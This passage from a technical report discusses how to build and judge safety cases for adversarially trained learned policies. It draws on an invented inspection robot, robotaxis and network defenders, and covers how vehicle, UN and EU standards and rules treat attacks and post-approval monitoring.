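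The attack rate may depend on whether cars have had the training. Suppose that people currently attack one run in 40,000, which is too few to justify the training. If someone publishes a method that works half the time on cars without the training, attacks on them might become ten times as common. The training would then prevent at least 100 units of harm per million runs, while causing 20 in ordinary driving. A company might reasonably accept slightly worse ordinary driving to guard against this, particularly if retraining and testing a whole fleet would take months.

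## Assembling and judging the safety case

An organisation deciding whether to use a learned policy has to combine many kinds of evidence, such as attack tests, failure rates and hardware checks. A safety case organises this evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) gives much the same definition for UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that work without human supervision.

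A safety case supports its main claim with smaller claims, each with its own evidence, and an argument for why the smaller claims are enough. It also lists its unproven assumptions and its doubts, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, the developer of the merging car might claim that it crashes in fewer than 1% of merges, with the 400 crash-free simulated runs as evidence. The argument is the zero-failure calculation, and the assumption is that simulated merges resemble real ones. One doubt is that copies of the same policy drove all the other cars in the simulation.

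### A case for one robot on one site

Suppose a water company wants a four-legged robot to inspect the pump hall at its Eastfield works. (The site and all its figures are invented.) The main claim is:

*In the Eastfield pump hall, walking at up to 0.5 metres per second with software version 4.2, the robot falls in at most 1% of attacks that last up to 30 seconds and combine pushes of up to 60 newtons with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees. If it does fall, it does not seriously injure anyone.*

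| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limits cover what happens in the hall | In 500 patrols, the orientation error never exceeded 2.2 degrees. Staff who bumped into the robot or leaned on it pushed with at most 45 newtons | The floor and the work done there stay the same | An oil spill could cause larger errors |
| New adversaries seldom make the robot fall in simulation | Of 2,000 adversaries trained against version 4.2, the strongest caused a fall in 0.3% of runs | The search was wide enough | Another kind of search might find a better attack |
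| The result holds on the real robot | The ten strongest attacks, run 300 times each on a padded copy of the floor, caused no falls | The test robot is typical | Worn joints may respond more slowly |
| Intruders cannot exceed the limits through the software | Updates need a digital signature, and a hired team failed to break in | The company keeps its signing keys secret | A member of staff could misuse a key |
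| A fall does little harm | Drop tests onto a dummy leg, with soft covers fitted | People near the robot are standing | Maintenance staff sometimes kneel |

The first three smaller claims support the 1% limit. The fourth is that attackers stay within the tested conditions, and the fifth covers the falls that still happen.

The weakest point is the search for attacks. For each of the ten attacks, 300 runs without a fall put an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate, but the main claim covers every attack within the limits, including undiscovered ones. The company could pay for a wider search, or it could narrow the claim to attacks that a stated amount of searching can find. Eklund's institute, RISE, works on a directed search method, which he describes as useful for scenarios that random tests are unlikely to reach. He also mentions formal proof, though it requires a lot of computing.

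The company might want to add a rule that staff keep 2 metres away from the robot. This would help against ordinary falls, but not when someone pushes the robot by hand, because that person is already within reach. For those attacks, the chance of the robot falling near a person is still 1%. Even if someone is within reach only 2% of the time, multiplying 1% by 2% to get 0.02% would understate the risk. Protection during a push has to come from the covers and the low speed.

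### Evidence for each of the five links

The water company only needs to know that the robot is safe. A developer who says that adversarial training made it safer must also establish each of the five links in that claim by comparing versions of the robot with and without the training.

| Link | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence that would refute it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy withstands its training adversary | Few failures, in several separate training runs | Failures stay about as common as before | Both versions against that adversary |
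| It withstands new adversaries | Wide searches at the full attack budget find little, or need far more computing than before | A newly trained adversary succeeds as often as it does against the ordinary version | New adversaries trained separately against each version |
| The improvement carries over to the real system | Attacks found in simulation also fail on the hardware | The advantage disappears on the hardware | Both versions on the same machine, in random order, with testers who don't know which is running |
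| The attacks resemble what causes harm in use | Incident records and trials with hired attackers fall within the threat model | Most harm comes from something outside it | Reconstructed incidents, run with both versions |
| The gain exceeds any loss in ordinary operation | The harm prevented outweighs any added harm over the plausible range of attack rates | Added harm in ordinary use is larger | Both versions in ordinary conditions, with enough runs to detect a loss that matters |

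For a fair comparison, the two versions should differ only in whether their extra training was adversarial or ordinary. Testers also have to give each version its own adversaries, with equal computing power and the same limits on what they can change. Reusing one version's attacks would make the other look more robust than it is.

Suppose an old robot falls in 40% of attacks and its adversarially trained successor falls in 5%. The successor also has better foot sensors and trained for twice as long. If the same successor falls in 12% of attacks when given an equal amount of ordinary training instead, adversarial training accounts for only 7 points of the 35-point improvement. The new robot is still much safer, but the better sensors and longer training account for the other 28 points.

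The right response depends on which link in the safety case is refuted. If a new adversary succeeds, engineers can repair the policy and attack it again. If real incidents fall outside the threat model, more training against the same adversary does not address them. If robust training reduces performance in ordinary use too much, the ordinary policy may be safer.

### Evidence for a robotaxi and a network defender

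A robotaxi travels among people who never agreed to the risk, on roads that its operator does not control. Its safety case needs:

- crash rates by severity, with the miles driven in each city and on each type of road, compared with human drivers in the same places;
- tests of the complete car with false signs, hidden vehicles and false GPS signals, recording whether it drove dangerously as well as whether it misread anything;
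- the number of times that people or obstacles trapped a car, and how long staff took to free it.

A network defender can do harm just by responding, so its case needs different evidence:

- the working hours that staff lose to false alarms when nobody is attacking;
- the time needed to reverse a wrong decision, measured on real machines;
- a list of the actions that need human approval, how long approval takes, and how often approved orders take effect;
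- results against newly trained attackers, including runs with no defender to confirm that the attacks work.

Rollback, the ability to undo an action, can change the result of a test. Defenders in Nyberg and colleagues' trial could not turn machines back on, so one early mistake could lose them about 1,100 points. The loss built up at 5 points per 30-second step, so reversing the mistake after 15 minutes would have limited it to 150 points.

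Human approval reduces false alarms but takes time. If staff need three minutes to approve a disconnection and an intruder needs one minute to reach the next computer, the intruder can reach three more computers before the defender acts. One compromise is to disconnect a suspicious machine at once, then reconnect it after 15 minutes unless someone confirms the decision. An intruder could wait for the reconnection, so the tests should include this tactic.

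### What vehicle standards require

Three standards each cover part of the safety of automated vehicles, which can leave some attacks covered by none of them. ISO 21448, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera misreading an unusual scene. Its scope includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO has kept that exclusion in the draft scope of a revision now under way.

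The vehicle cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, sets engineering requirements for managing cyber risk from a vehicle's first design to its disposal (ISO, 2021). It standardises the process but prescribes no specific technology or solution (SAE International, *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles*, 2021). A manufacturer therefore has to assess threats and deal with them, but does not have to use adversarial training or any particular attack test. A second edition was in development in December 2025 (Krzeszewski, *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, 2025). Two companion documents, one on how rigorous the security work should be and the other on testing it, were then due in early 2026 (HORIBA MIRA, *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, 2025).

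UL 4600, UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, comes closest to covering the whole safety case. The third and latest edition, from 2023, includes physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, and foreseeable abuse. It requires an information security plan and lists some points specific to autonomous vehicles, but leaves the details to other standards. It sets no pass mark for the vehicle. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that UL 4600 concerns the quality of the safety argument and does not prescribe a test.

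A sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign could go unexamined under these standards. The team applying ISO 21448 might class it as a cyber threat and leave it out, while the security team might treat it as a perception problem, since nobody has broken into the car. A good safety case prevents this by assigning every attack in the threat model to a particular team.

### The UN rules on automated driving

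In June 2026, a United Nations forum agreed common rules for automated driving that require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems and show that their virtual tests are credible (UN News, 2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions of the rules. The first is a regulation that binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the European Union. The second is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, where each government decides whether to use it.

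The regulation, number 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July and will treat it as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027.

Manufacturers will have to present a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The rules also cover cybersecurity, software updates, foreseeable misuse and safe fallback. But they rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. One of the Japanese co-chairs explained this in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The manufacturer and the approving authority will therefore largely determine how hard the policy is attacked in testing.

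Comparison with a human driver sets a demanding standard for some attacks but is unhelpful for others. A careful person would recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it, and could get out and move a traffic cone. No human driver navigates by a network's reading of GPS coordinates, so there is no obvious human standard for handling a false position. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let each manufacturer explain how it applies the comparison, with no method presumed better than another.

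Officials are still working on gaps. GlobalAutoRegs, which catalogues papers from these meetings, lists a British paper from September 2026 that identified requirements with no matching provision for assessing them. A Japanese paper from October raises the concern that investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or trace its cause when one AI model does everything from perception to decision-making.

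### European law on AI and machinery

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act deals with attacks on learned systems more directly than any of these vehicle rules. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must include measures against tampered training data and against inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no attack budget or failure rate, so a provider would still have to justify its own.

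However, Article 15 does not apply directly to most of the systems discussed here. Cars fall under vehicle law instead, which the EU has to bring into line with the Act's requirements over time. One of the Act's recitals excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure, so a typical network defender would not count as one.

Robots were due to come under the article until July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved machinery to the group of products that sector-specific law governs. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The new law also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. *AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, objects that this delay lets companies deploy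 potentially harmful systems for longer without the full safeguards.

The Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from January 2027, requires a machine's control system to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that would create a hazard, where the risk justifies it. For the Eastfield robot, the company would have to argue that its limits on pushes and false readings cover the reasonably foreseeable attacks, or that other safeguards deal with the rest.

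ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and one for the installation around it. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements for cases where a breach could affect safety. The standard mostly concerns robot arms and does not require training adversaries against a learned controller. ISO has been developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, and that standard would suit a walking robot better.

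There appears to be no equivalent of UL 4600 for learned network defenders. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of whose duties start in December 2027, covers security software and other digital products. But it concerns weaknesses in the product, such as a flaw that lets an intruder take it over, not whether the product makes good decisions about other computers. General standards for managing AI have the same limitation. A buyer would have to write the missing requirements into a contract, starting with the items in the list above. There may be no standard because no learned defender is known to be in production.

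### After approval

A safety case covers a particular version of a system in particular conditions, so the operator has to check that both still apply. At Eastfield, the robot could record its largest orientation error on every patrol. An error of 3.4 degrees would be outside the conditions the case covers, even if the robot did not fall. The company should then stop the patrols or show that the robot is safe at the larger error.

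Near misses can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. GlobalAutoRegs lists a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes that tested simple measurements as warning signs. Judged by distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash would look more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). Such measurements are of little use against someone who boxes in a stationary taxi, so operators also need to count obstructions and suspected attacks.

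Incident reports are useful only if the right events count as incidents. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) notes that the UN rules require a report when a car fails to reach a safe fallback state, but not when it reaches that state in an unsafe place. A taxi that stops as designed across a tram line might go unreported unless it causes a crash or meets another reporting threshold. For cyber incidents, a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would cover any threat to a safety-relevant control unit. It is unclear whether that would include a sticker that fools a camera without touching the car's electronics.

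Every system also needs a fallback mode. The robot can lower itself to the floor, the taxi can pull over, and the defender can hand control to a fixed playbook. An attacker may try to trigger the fallback, so tests should measure how easily an attacker can do this and how long the system takes to resume normal service. The fallback should also not depend on the part under attack; for example, a robot cannot safely walk back to its charger when an attack has disrupted its navigation.

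Testers should retest the system after any change to the policy, sensors, hardware or site, any new published attack, and any incident outside the threat model. Repeating old attacks takes little time and shows whether an update has undone an earlier fix. Testers still need to train new adversaries, as the Go studies showed.

How much testing each update needs is already disputed. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system for vehicles (also listed by GlobalAutoRegs). It would regulate how companies develop and monitor their models, so that each model update wouldn't need fresh approval. Manufacturers could then release repairs quickly. But a sound process can still produce a bad trained policy, because repeated runs of the same training program can give very different results, as they did with KEEP. Even if the authorities don't approve each update, manufacturers should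 test every new version against attacks before releasing it. They could release an urgent repair after a shorter test, with tighter operating limits until the full test is complete.

### When a safety case becomes advocacy

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The developer of an adversarially trained policy can easily produce such evidence by choosing a weak attacker, reporting the average result and leaving attacks that the policy handles badly out of the threat model.

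In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, partly because the people preparing it assumed that such a long-serving aircraft was safe. An independent adviser had supported the work without checking it properly.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' trade association, makes a related objection. It supported adoption of the UN template but argued that rules about a company's processes depend on the judgement of the people involved, and that third-party review does not solve this. It prefers measurable requirements. Its members have an interest in lighter oversight, but the criticism is fair because two assessors could disagree about whether a search for attacks was thorough enough. Fixed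 tests avoid this problem, but a developer can train a policy to pass them without making it secure against other attacks.

Independent assessment is the usual safeguard, but its value depends on what the assessor checks. According to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly checks that the case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team judge its technical substance. The developer does not have to publish the case. A well-organised case could pass such an audit even if its evidence came from tests that used weak attacks.

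A stronger challenge would give outside attackers the finished policy, the simulator and enough computing power to train their own adversaries. They should be free to question the threat model as well as attack within it, and their pay should not depend on the result. The developer and the attackers should agree in advance what would refute each claim. The final report should include the strongest attack and how much searching it took to find, even if some details stay confidential until engineers have fixed the flaw.

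The attackers need testing too. The developer could ask a separate team to prepare ten policies with known weaknesses and hide them among the ones that the attackers examine. The attackers' failure to break the real policy is fairly reassuring if they find the weaknesses in nine of the ten, but means very little if they find only two. Even a high score may overstate their ability, because natural weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones.
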